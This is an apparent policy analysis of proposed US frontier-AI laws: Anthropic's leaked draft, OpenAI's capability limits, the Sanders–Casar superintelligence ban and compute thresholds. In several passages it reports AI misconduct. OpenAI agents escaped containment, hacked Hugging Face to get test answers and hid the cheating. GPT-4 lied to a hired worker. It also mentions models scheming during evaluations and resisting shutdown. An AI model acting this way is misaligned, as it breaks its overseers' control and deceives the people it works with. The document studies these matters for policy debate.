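The court's role drew the angriest response. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. A judge with no training in virology, for example, would have to decide afresh whether a model's answers could help someone make a virus. Judges usually give some weight to an agency's technical judgment, and under the FRONTIER Act they could overturn a final order only if it was unreasonable or unlawful.

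The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would cause to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. This omission could decide a close case, but it may matter less than it seems, because Commerce would have to prove the danger to win, so the judge would already have heard about it.

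If a model earns $10 billion a year and has a 1 percent chance of helping someone kill 5,000 people in the next month, the expected loss is 50 lives, or $650 million at the $13 million a life used earlier. Suspending the model for that month would cost the developer about $830 million in sales, so a judge who compared only those two figures would leave it running.

Under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. Hashim, who edits the AI policy publication Transformer, finds this indefensible given that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI may be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027. Anthropic has suffered from one administration's decisions, so it has reason to want rules that officials cannot rewrite. But Congress has so far passed none of the bills on frontier models, and the draft would also stop most states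 from filling the gap. Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing institute, argued that a law preempting state safety rules should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

The two texts treat state law similarly. Anthropic's draft would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois but leave in place laws on child safety and civil rights. The New York and Illinois frontier laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so early passage would have displaced them almost as soon as they began.

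The added bar on state suspensions has led to the most serious criticism of the draft, that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. A state attorney general might now ask a state judge to halt a model as a public nuisance. Nobody knows whether such a suit would succeed, but the draft would prohibit it if it were based on catastrophic risk. Injured people could still sue for damages, but that would be little help after a disaster large enough to bankrupt the developer.

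### Where critics thought the draft was better

Hashim also credits the draft with "meaningful improvements" over the FRONTIER Act in three areas: developers' security, failures of containment, and automated AI research.

The provisions on containment and research address dangers that arise inside the company. One is a containment failure, such as the escape that reached Hugging Face in July. The FRONTIER Act has no specific rules to prevent such escapes.

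Automated AI research means using models to develop better models. It can increase a company's capabilities quickly without any product reaching the public, so a law that focuses on release may apply too late. Security matters for a similar reason, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets everything the research produced, and no order to the developer can recover them.

These provisions don't depend on the draft's weak evaluators or its court procedure, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors could copy them into their own bill without the rest.

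### Anthropic's reply

*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) says the leak put Anthropic on the defensive. Within days Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, published a long response. He said that Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to know what its June framework would look like as legislation, and that the text did not include everything the company hoped to see in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the response and disputes it point by point.

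Cimino conceded most on preemption. He called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and that the draft already preserved state whistleblower laws and common-law liability and resolved ambiguities in the states' favor. He added that the draft included preemption partly because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that leaves regulation unconstrained. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, replied that Anthropic itself had made a very strong federal standard its condition for overriding state law, and that the draft did not meet that condition.

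Cimino defended the basic design of the procedure for blocking models but said that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent dangers from workplaces and chemicals. That comparison supports his critics, because under the Occupational Safety and Health Act a judge can issue a temporary order, lasting up to five days, before hearing from the employer. Mowshowitz sees this as stopping the danger first and arguing afterwards, and he wants the same for AI, with a quick challenge in court. He adds that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company.

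Such a procedure would also fix the opposite problem in the FRONTIER Act, which prevents courts from reviewing a provisional order for up to 45 days. Commerce could act immediately, and a court could review its evidence within a week.

Cimino also said that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If so, Anthropic's text would leave in place the power that Commerce used against Fable 5. This seems to conflict with the ban on suspensions by other officials, unless that ban covers only actions based on catastrophic risk. In that case, an administration could avoid the court by giving a different reason, much as it could under the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause.

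The third dispute was over how large a disaster had to be to meet the bill's threshold. Cimino said that Anthropic had taken its threshold from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" it. Mowshowitz thinks lower thresholds were always better on the merits, and that accidents such as the one at Hugging Face have now made them politically possible. What the model did in that accident was alarming, but it killed nobody, and officials would have struggled to prove an imminent risk of 50 deaths, the current threshold.

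Dario Amodei gave a different account on 7 December. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, but that his team had gone beyond the intended scope and made mistakes. He also said that the text was not quite a bill and that he had never read it.

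Cimino had called the draft a translation of the company's framework, so the two accounts differ on whether it reflected what Anthropic wanted. Amodei's version weakens the theory that he personally traded safety for business interests, but it does not undo the draft's effect on the offices that received it. Mowshowitz mainly objected that a circulated text serves as an opening request, which negotiators then weaken further.

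### A speed limit on self-improvement

Anthropic was by then asking for much more than its draft contained. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November, outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. They would see problems that a visiting auditor might miss. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily.

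The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor without human help. A developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help create the next one. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. The company also said it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

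Amodei's 90-day wait is as long as the review in the Romney bill, but it would apply to work inside the company, which outsiders cannot easily see, rather than to public release. An inspector would have to know which model wrote which piece of research code. Embedded evaluators could find that out, so the speed limit would probably depend on them.

The reason for the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 is that a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, whereas a law would delay all American developers equally. It would not delay foreign developers, so Amodei's plan also includes coordination with China and continued export controls. He rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

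Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this underestimates the time required. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing to it.

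Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The objection matters for the choice of law because a wait of two or three months is a sensible precaution if developers mostly know how to make these systems safe and need time to do it carefully, but only postpones the problem if they don't know how.

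### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026).

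The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in a test passage, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A better model might give each a probability of one half, which would make its perplexity 2. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity. Models divide text into tokens differently, so companies would first have to agree on a passage and a way of counting.

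Unlike a compute threshold, this measure applies to the finished model, so it would catch a developer that used better algorithms to get the same result from fewer operations. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily game it.

He also warned that it would push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. That training can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A developer could then stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous. Perplexity might work as one trigger among several, but only alongside tests of particular abilities.

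Altman and Brockman proposed an agreement among companies rather than a statute. A developer could refuse to join, or could leave when the limit began to cost it money. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products could also break antitrust law, so even a voluntary scheme might need Congress's help. Still, requiring a developer to demonstrate safeguards before going further resembles the licensing that Altman recommended in 2023 and called disastrous in 2025, except that the companies would run it.

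### Other companies and campaign money

Google, Meta and Microsoft appear to have been less specific about the law they want. In March 2025 Google asked the White House to support federal preemption of state rules on frontier models, and OpenAI sought relief from state laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. In 2026 Google, Meta and Microsoft made voluntary promises to the executive branch, through CAISI's testing agreements, the White House's joint commitment or both. These arrangements let a company say it already accepts scrutiny without helping to write a law that could penalize it.

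Trade associations have not been much clearer. TechNet, whose members include the three companies, took no position on the most disputed parts of the FRONTIER Act. An association has to speak for members who disagree, so this is weak evidence of what any one of them wants.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who favor AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Leading the Future, a super PAC, planned to spend $125 million during the year on candidates who prefer lighter regulation. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Brockman was an early backer of Leading the Future, which is hard to reconcile with the limits he proposed in November, unless he wanted companies to set them without Congress.

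Anthropic also influenced the Senate bill that Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar were preparing. People who spoke to Gold in September considered it the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Sources cited by Punchbowl and relayed by Newsquawk (2026) said that the three senators later came close to proposing it, but that disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold.

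## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence. The plans that Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published two months later would let companies keep advancing AI within limits. Some outlets, including MeriTalk, treated the announcement as the bill's introduction, but the sponsors did not release the text until 23 September. The Senate version is S. 5493.

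The bill would outlaw artificial superintelligence and any system with certain traits that could lead to it. It would also halt work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

### The accidents behind the bill

The sponsors' main evidence was the July escape that reached Hugging Face. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors added that Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies.

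According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents hacked Hugging Face during a safety exercise to find the answers to their assignment, not to overthrow anyone. They tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. OpenAI had therefore failed to contain its models and to notice promptly what they were doing. The sponsors reasonably conclude that companies in this position should not build anything more capable, but the accident also supports the much narrower containment rules that Subramanyam wanted to add to the FRONTIER Act.

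The announcement also warned that people had used AI to create new viruses and that AI could help produce biological weapons. This evidence is weaker without more detail. In a well-known 2025 project, for instance, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design viruses that infect only bacteria.

Sanders and Casar presented the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. Meta and OpenAI had said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could not make a system safe, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors said that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to honor these pledges. But the companies had promised to stop only if their safeguards fell behind, and each would decide for itself when that had happened. S. 5493 would stop them all at once, without requiring a finding about any particular company.

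### What counts as superintelligence

S. 5493 would ban any system that meets either of its two definitions of artificial superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the first as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second as a system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

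The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, S. 2938, defines the same term more narrowly. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists three traits, all of which a system must have to meet the definition.

| | S. 2938 (2025) | Sponsors' summary of 3 September 2026 | S. 5493 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability compared with people | Matches or exceeds human cognition in most domains | Matches or exceeds it in a broad range of domains or tasks | Exceeds it in most domains or tasks |
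| Other traits | Operates on its own for long periods; could modify itself to escape human control | Could disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government | Could destroy or disempower humanity |
| How many a system needs | All three | Either one | Either one |
| Consequence | The Energy Department plans how to prevent or manage it | Ban | Ban |

S. 5493 would ban a system that outperforms people at most intellectual work, even if it acts only when someone asks it a question and cannot alter itself. S. 2938 would not count such a system as superintelligence. The bills differ in the same way on a specialized system that could plan a devastating pandemic but was useless at everything else.

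A law that carries prison sentences would normally need a tighter definition than a study program, but in this bill the study program has the tighter one. The sponsors could answer that a ban limited to systems already able to act alone and evade control would come too late to be enforced. That is a good argument for acting before all three traits appear together, but it doesn't justify permanently forbidding a system that lacks two of them.

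The bill uses "exceed" where the Sanders and Casar summary uses "match or exceed", so it would allow a system that only equals human ability. But the reported definition does not specify which humans to compare the system with. Today's best models may already outperform an average adult on most text-only tasks. If the comparison is with the leading specialist in each field, the ban would begin much later.

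In a television clip on Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar describes superintelligence as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off. The bill's first definition is broader, because it would also cover a highly capable system that reliably shut down when asked.

The definition based on destroying humanity has a different problem, which is that no laboratory can test whether a system could do it. Examiners could measure only the skills a system would need, such as hacking, planning and designing pathogens, and then argue about whether those skills add up to a threat to everyone. In practice, the bill would work mostly through its rules on individual traits.

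### The precursor traits

The bill calls these "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Del Schlangen, writing in Reason in November, quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. From Schlangen's article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
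- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one of these traits. Deployment includes internal use, so developers could not keep a dangerous model for themselves, which the Romney bill would have allowed.

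The word "possess" extends the ban well beyond developers. A hospital that downloaded an open-weight model with one of the traits would possess an illegal system, even if it used the model only to summarize patients' records. The word "fund" could extend the ban to someone who invested in a company after reading that its models could hack. No other federal proposal on frontier models puts such users and investors at risk of prosecution.

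### Would the list ban current models?

Schlangen's main objection is that it would, and applying the traits to public models largely supports him.

Deception is the easiest trait to find. During a test before its release in 2023, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment so that a worker it had hired online would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. Any model that can write persuasive text or play a liar in a story has some capacity to deceive.

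In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The bill forbids the capacity to give this help. Safeguards lower the chance that a customer gets it, but it is unclear whether they remove the capacity.

The sponsors said in their September press release, which Schlangen quotes, that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". Security teams use public models to find flaws in software, and the same skill lets a model exploit those flaws.

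The same press release stated that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. If the rate rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for more than half of the increase, the rate without AI would have been below 1.5, so AI would have made progress more than a third faster. Lawyers could dispute whether that counts as "greatly". Schlangen points out that the word applies only to "accelerate", so a model that can automate AI research would be illegal however little time it saved.

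Self-modification is less clear. A public model usually cannot change its own parameters while it answers a question, but an agent that works on a computer can rewrite its stored instructions, build itself new tools or start a training run on a copy of an open-weight model. Whether these actions count as self-modification depends on how a court interprets a system's "functions".

Courts could read the list more narrowly. They resolve serious doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor, so a judge might decide that automating AI research means doing the whole job without people. A judge might also find the phrase "could lead to" too vague, since the Constitution requires criminal laws to give fair notice of what they forbid. But a company would be unwise to rely on either argument when its executives faced prison, particularly after the sponsors had announced that existing models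 could do the things on the list.

Sanders and Casar see the overlap as a reason to pass the bill, arguing that current systems are already dangerous and Congress has done nothing. Casar has also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke of AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call. The two positions are consistent only if the traits leave the most useful models legal, but many scientists use general-purpose models that can also write code, deceive and hack.

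Schlangen also objects in principle to banning systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This part of the criticism is weaker, because the law already forbids people to keep nerve gas or homemade bombs, where waiting for the harm would defeat the purpose. But nerve gas has almost no other use, whereas a model that can hack may be used almost entirely for ordinary programming.

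Adding thresholds to the list of banned capabilities would deal with much of the problem. The Romney bill's test, for example, compared what people could do with a model and without it. If the ban covered only models that greatly raised an amateur's chance of making a pathogen, it would leave most current uses alone. Banning any capacity to help does not distinguish between a model that explains a textbook and one that guides someone through the whole process.

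### The pause on advanced AI

The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations and would start immediately. In June, Anthropic had proposed the same threshold for independent testing, and the European Union's AI Act uses it to identify models that may pose systemic risks.

At the chip prices assumed earlier, training at this scale would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups could afford. The pause would also cover models that fall below the 10^26 threshold in some other bills, including most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

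According to Stan, the pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This condition looks easier to meet than the one in Sanders's data center moratorium, which would last until Congress passed further laws. But a president or Congress that disliked the department could keep it from being fully staffed by leaving posts empty or unfunded. If they disliked the pause instead, they could fill the posts quickly and issue short, permissive rules.

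Even willing officials would need time. President George W. Bush signed the law creating the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and most of its agencies joined it in March 2003, but they brought their existing staff. The government has no comparable workforce for AI, and CAISI is a small office. Federal agencies also often take a year or more to write a major rule. A pause of two or three years seems more likely than one of a few months.

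Progress below the threshold would continue during the pause. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 23 over three years, so a developer that stayed just under 10^25 operations could match a model that would have needed about 2 × 10^26 when the pause began. The pause would probably slow this trend, because researchers learn a lot from their largest training runs, but the department would still have to lower the threshold or monitor models below it.

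### Permission from a Department of Artificial Intelligence

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Like a bank charter, it would give the company itself permission to operate. The department's rules would also require companies to submit plans before developing a system and to get final approval before releasing it to the public. An advisory board of AI experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice.

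In 2023, Ossoff asked Microsoft's president who would hold the licence. Under S. 5493, the government would approve the company, examine its plans and then approve the finished system. A developer with an excellent record could still fail at the last step, so it might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model it could not sell.

The department would also lack an agreed safety test, and the precursor list would make this problem harder to solve because examiners would have to establish that a model had none of the six traits. They can show that a model can hack by watching it do so, but if it fails, they may have asked in the wrong way or the model may have been scheming.

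The bill could discourage developers from testing their models for banned traits. If a company trained a model with the department's approval and then found through testing that it deceived users, the company would knowingly possess a banned system. A competitor that ran fewer tests could more easily claim ignorance, although deliberately avoiding the evidence can itself be reckless. Developers would need firm protection from prosecution if they promptly reported a banned trait and secured the model.

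### Removing abilities and destroying systems

According to the sponsors' summary, the department would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle. Officials would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting a shutdown command or carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligent system.

Removing a dangerous skill from a model is difficult. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the underlying skill in place. Leaving material such as virology papers out of the training data is more thorough, and may work for knowledge confined to a few thousand documents. It is much less promising for hacking or AI research, because both rely on ordinary programming, and a model that cannot program would be far less useful to customers.

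Destroying a system would mean deleting every copy of its parameters, including backups and copies on rented computers. Officials could check this reasonably well if the developer had kept the model to itself, but they could do nothing about copies that thieves or members of the public had already taken abroad. The developer would also still have its data, code and the people who knew how to build the system, so preventing it from rebuilding the system would depend mostly on the ban on development.

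### Dissolution and prison

The summary of 3 September includes a "corporate death penalty", meaning dissolution, for companies that break or evade the ban or the pause. The largest developers could afford the minimum fine in S. 2938, but they would take the threat of dissolution seriously.

The penalty may be too severe to use. Google's parent company also runs a search engine, an email service and a video site that billions of people rely on, so few prosecutors would want to close it over one model. The penalty also could not be reversed. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a criminal conviction in 2002, and tens of thousands of people had lost their jobs by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Forcing a company to sell or shut its AI division would be a more credible threat.

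Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum in the Romney bill and the FRONTIER Act. Sanders and Casar said this resembled existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Schlangen objects that the penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it anyway without good reason. An engineer who continued a training run after a colleague warned that the model might soon be able to hack could meet that definition.

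Recklessness is a defensible standard because a superintelligence might kill millions of people and because proving that a developer intended to build one would often be impossible. But the standard works well only when people can tell what they are risking. Combined with traits as broad as deception, it could expose almost anyone who trains a large language model to liability.

### A ban at home before one abroad

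The bill would make it US policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The new department would work with the State Department on international agreements, and the sponsors' summary mentions export controls and coordination with allies.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That treaty, signed in 1987, let inspectors visit missile bases and watch the missiles being destroyed. Inspectors could likewise visit data centers, which are hard to hide, but they would also have to find out what the chips inside were doing. Reagan did not give up American missiles until the Soviet Union agreed to give up its own, whereas S. 5493 would take effect in the United States without waiting for other countries to agree.

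Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a compulsory pause in only one country. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own appetite for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair argument against self-regulation, but it doesn't address the concern that China might not pause.

The effect of an American ban depends largely on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If nobody could, the country that built one first would gain nothing, and a ban would at least stop the most advanced developers. If the first country to build one could control it, stopping alone might give a rival a decisive advantage. Trump takes the second view. The day before the bill came out, he told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to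 control" AI.

Amodei has also rejected a halt, partly for this reason. Altman and Brockman's plan would allow superintelligence once a company had shown adequate safeguards. The bill's ban is permanent, so a system would need a new act of Congress even if everyone agreed it was safe.

### Endorsements, criticism and record

Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an "existential catastrophe for humanity". Cappelletti reports that other AI company employees and experts signed on.

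Their support carries some weight because they know the technology and took a professional risk by speaking. It doesn't show how common their view is among their colleagues. None of the leading developers appears to have backed the bill, though several of their chief executives wanted more government oversight. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that tech executives were urging the United Nations to act on the day Sanders and Casar released the text.

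Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but called for "a more measured approach" than a ban. Earlier that month he had urged Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable, verifiable deal on AI. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, also called for an agreement with China, but on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would be much easier to negotiate than a ban.

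Axios saw the proposal as a sign that Sanders believes the public wants far more aggressive AI policy, and noted that he and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, had found common cause against data centers. Cappelletti thought S. 5493 was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Neither chamber appears to have acted on the bill since September.

### Casar's "skinny bill"

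In November Casar suggested starting with a narrower bill. A day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that "we cannot just allow RSI to go unabated" and that a "skinny bill" against it would be a priority in the new Congress, perhaps with some Republican support. He said the restriction would last until people had better control of the situation, so it would be closer to a moratorium than to the permanent ban in S. 5493.

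When asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill. Schlangen notes that S. 5493 uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The closest thing to a definition is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. If Casar copied that into a short bill, it would still ban models that have this ability, even if nobody used them for AI research.

A more precise law would ban developers from letting AI systems choose experiments, run them and train their successors while people merely look on. Researchers already use models to write code and analyze experiments, and few people want to make that a crime. Congress could forbid a developer to train a new frontier model unless named employees had understood and approved the main design decisions. Companies could still use AI heavily, but development could move no faster than those employees could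 follow the AI's work.

Enforcement would be difficult, because the forbidden research would run on the same computers as the permitted kind, and an employee could approve a hundred decisions a day without understanding any of them. An inspector could check the dates under Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, but the wait would only slow the cycle, which Casar wants to stop. Either rule would probably need people inside the company who did not answer to its managers, such as the embedded evaluators that Amodei also proposed.

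## One model under every bill

Whether Casar's short bill applies would depend on how a company does its research. Whether most of the bills already written apply depends on how much compute was used to train a model, and two hypothetical models of equal ability show how much that choice matters.

### Two models with the same abilities

The large model has 1 trillion active parameters, which are the ones used to process a given token, and its developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens. Many current models have several times as many parameters in total, but those not used for a token add no operations. By the formula given earlier, training took 1.02 × 10^26 operations.

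The lean model comes from a rival with better methods. It has 500 billion active parameters, and its developer used 11.3 trillion tokens:

6 × 5 × 10^11 × 1.13 × 10^13 ≈ 3.4 × 10^25 operations

With the chips and prices assumed earlier, the large model takes 98 days and about $140 million to train. The lean model takes 33 days and $47 million, about a third as much, and gets the same scores on every test, including tests of whether it can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network.

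A gap of this size is ordinary. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a threefold gain in efficiency takes about seven months, so the lean model could be what a competent developer builds seven months after the large one.

This section assumes each proposal is law as written and its offices are running. Each developer has had $6 billion in revenue and spent $12 billion on AI development over the past three years, and neither has trained a bigger model before.

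| Proposal | Large model | Lean model | Before training | Before internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Covered | Covered | Register; perhaps hold a licence | Nothing separate | Test the model and hold a licence |
| Romney bill (2024) | Covered | Not covered | Follow security and red-teaming standards | Keep following them | Run the official test and give notice |
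| S. 2938 (2025) | Covered | Not covered | Hand over materials if asked | Hand over materials if asked | Take part in the testing program |
| Data center moratorium (2026) | Only its data center | Only its data center | Use a site that already exists | Nothing | Nothing, until Congress passes further laws |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Covered | Not covered | Nothing the first time; later, a disclosure statement on file | Follow the company's own framework | Publish a report |
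| Superintelligence ban (2026) | Covered | Covered | Wait for the pause to end, then get a charter and submit plans | Make sure the model has no banned trait | Get final approval |

The proposals also differ in who could stop a model they cover and what disobedience would cost.

| Proposal | Who could stop a covered model | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | The oversight body, by refusing a licence | None stated |
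| Romney bill | The under secretary, after a review | Up to 10 years in prison for deploying a prohibited model; otherwise up to $1 million a day |
| S. 2938 | Nobody, if the developer takes part in the program | At least $1 million a day |
| Data center moratorium | Nobody; a court could probably stop construction | None stated |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | Up to $1 million a day; for defying an order, up to $10 million a day and 10 years in prison |
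| Superintelligence ban | The new department, or a prosecutor | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would become a frontier developer when it starts training its first frontier model. It would then have at least 90 days to publish a framework, register and hire an auditor. The large model takes 98 days to train, so a new developer could do nearly all of the training before any of those duties were due, though it would have to report serious incidents from the start.

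The large model is also only 2 percent over the threshold. If its developer used 16.6 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion, the total would be 9.96 × 10^25 operations, and the Romney bill, S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act would all stop applying. Customers would hardly notice the difference. The developer would then have to be careful with later training, because the House text counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, so another round of training could push a model over the threshold months after its release. S. 2938 is less clear about what to count. It defines computing power to include the resources used to "validate, deploy, and run" models, but its threshold depends on what a developer used for training.

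### What the lean model would escape

Under those three bills, the lean model's developer would have no duties, despite its $6 billion in revenue. The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending tests apply only to companies that have already met the compute test. The Secretary of Commerce could not suspend the lean model either. An emergency order can cover a model below the threshold if a developer bound by the order trained it substantially on the suspended model's outputs, but this would not cover a model that a rival built independently.

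The lean developer would also lose some protection. The emergency procedure would be the exclusive route only for frontier models, so Commerce could still use export controls against the lean model, as it did against Fable 5, with no hearing or deadline. States could not impose their own disclosure or audit rules instead, because the bill preempts such rules for developers of any AI model.

Suppose both models break out of a test and get into another company's computers. If the escape counts as a loss of control, the FRONTIER Act gives the large model's developer 72 hours to report it, while the lean model's developer does not have to report it. State law may not help much, even for a large model. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*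 (Pho, 2026).

A threshold of 10^25 operations, as in the superintelligence ban's pause and Anthropic's June framework, would cover both models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares Anthropic's plan to aviation regulation and contrasts it with the federal framework OpenAI had published eight days earlier. OpenAI's evaluator could not block a deployment, so the companies disagreed about whether anyone should be able to stop a model that does badly in testing.

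The data center moratorium would treat the two models alike, but it might encourage developers to build more lean models, because a developer that cannot add chips has a strong reason to get the same ability from fewer operations. If Congress also passed a testing bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, the moratorium would push developers toward the kind of model that the testing bill doesn't cover.

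### Does 10^26 still mark the frontier?

The threshold was a reasonable marker not long ago. In October 2025, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded it, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis of SB 53 (2025). Like the FRONTIER Act, SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

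*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discloses that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fell below the marker, which is the best evidence that it has become less reliable. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Kaplan's remark that many of the models used "considerably less". The post adds that Anthropic has since confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so a law that counts every stage of training would still not cover these models.

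The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic having trained its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, with more than 10^26 operations and several Opus models with fewer. Nesov now guesses that an Opus 4 model has about 450 billion active parameters and was trained on 60 tokens per active parameter, or 27 trillion tokens in total, which would take about 7.3 × 10^25 operations.

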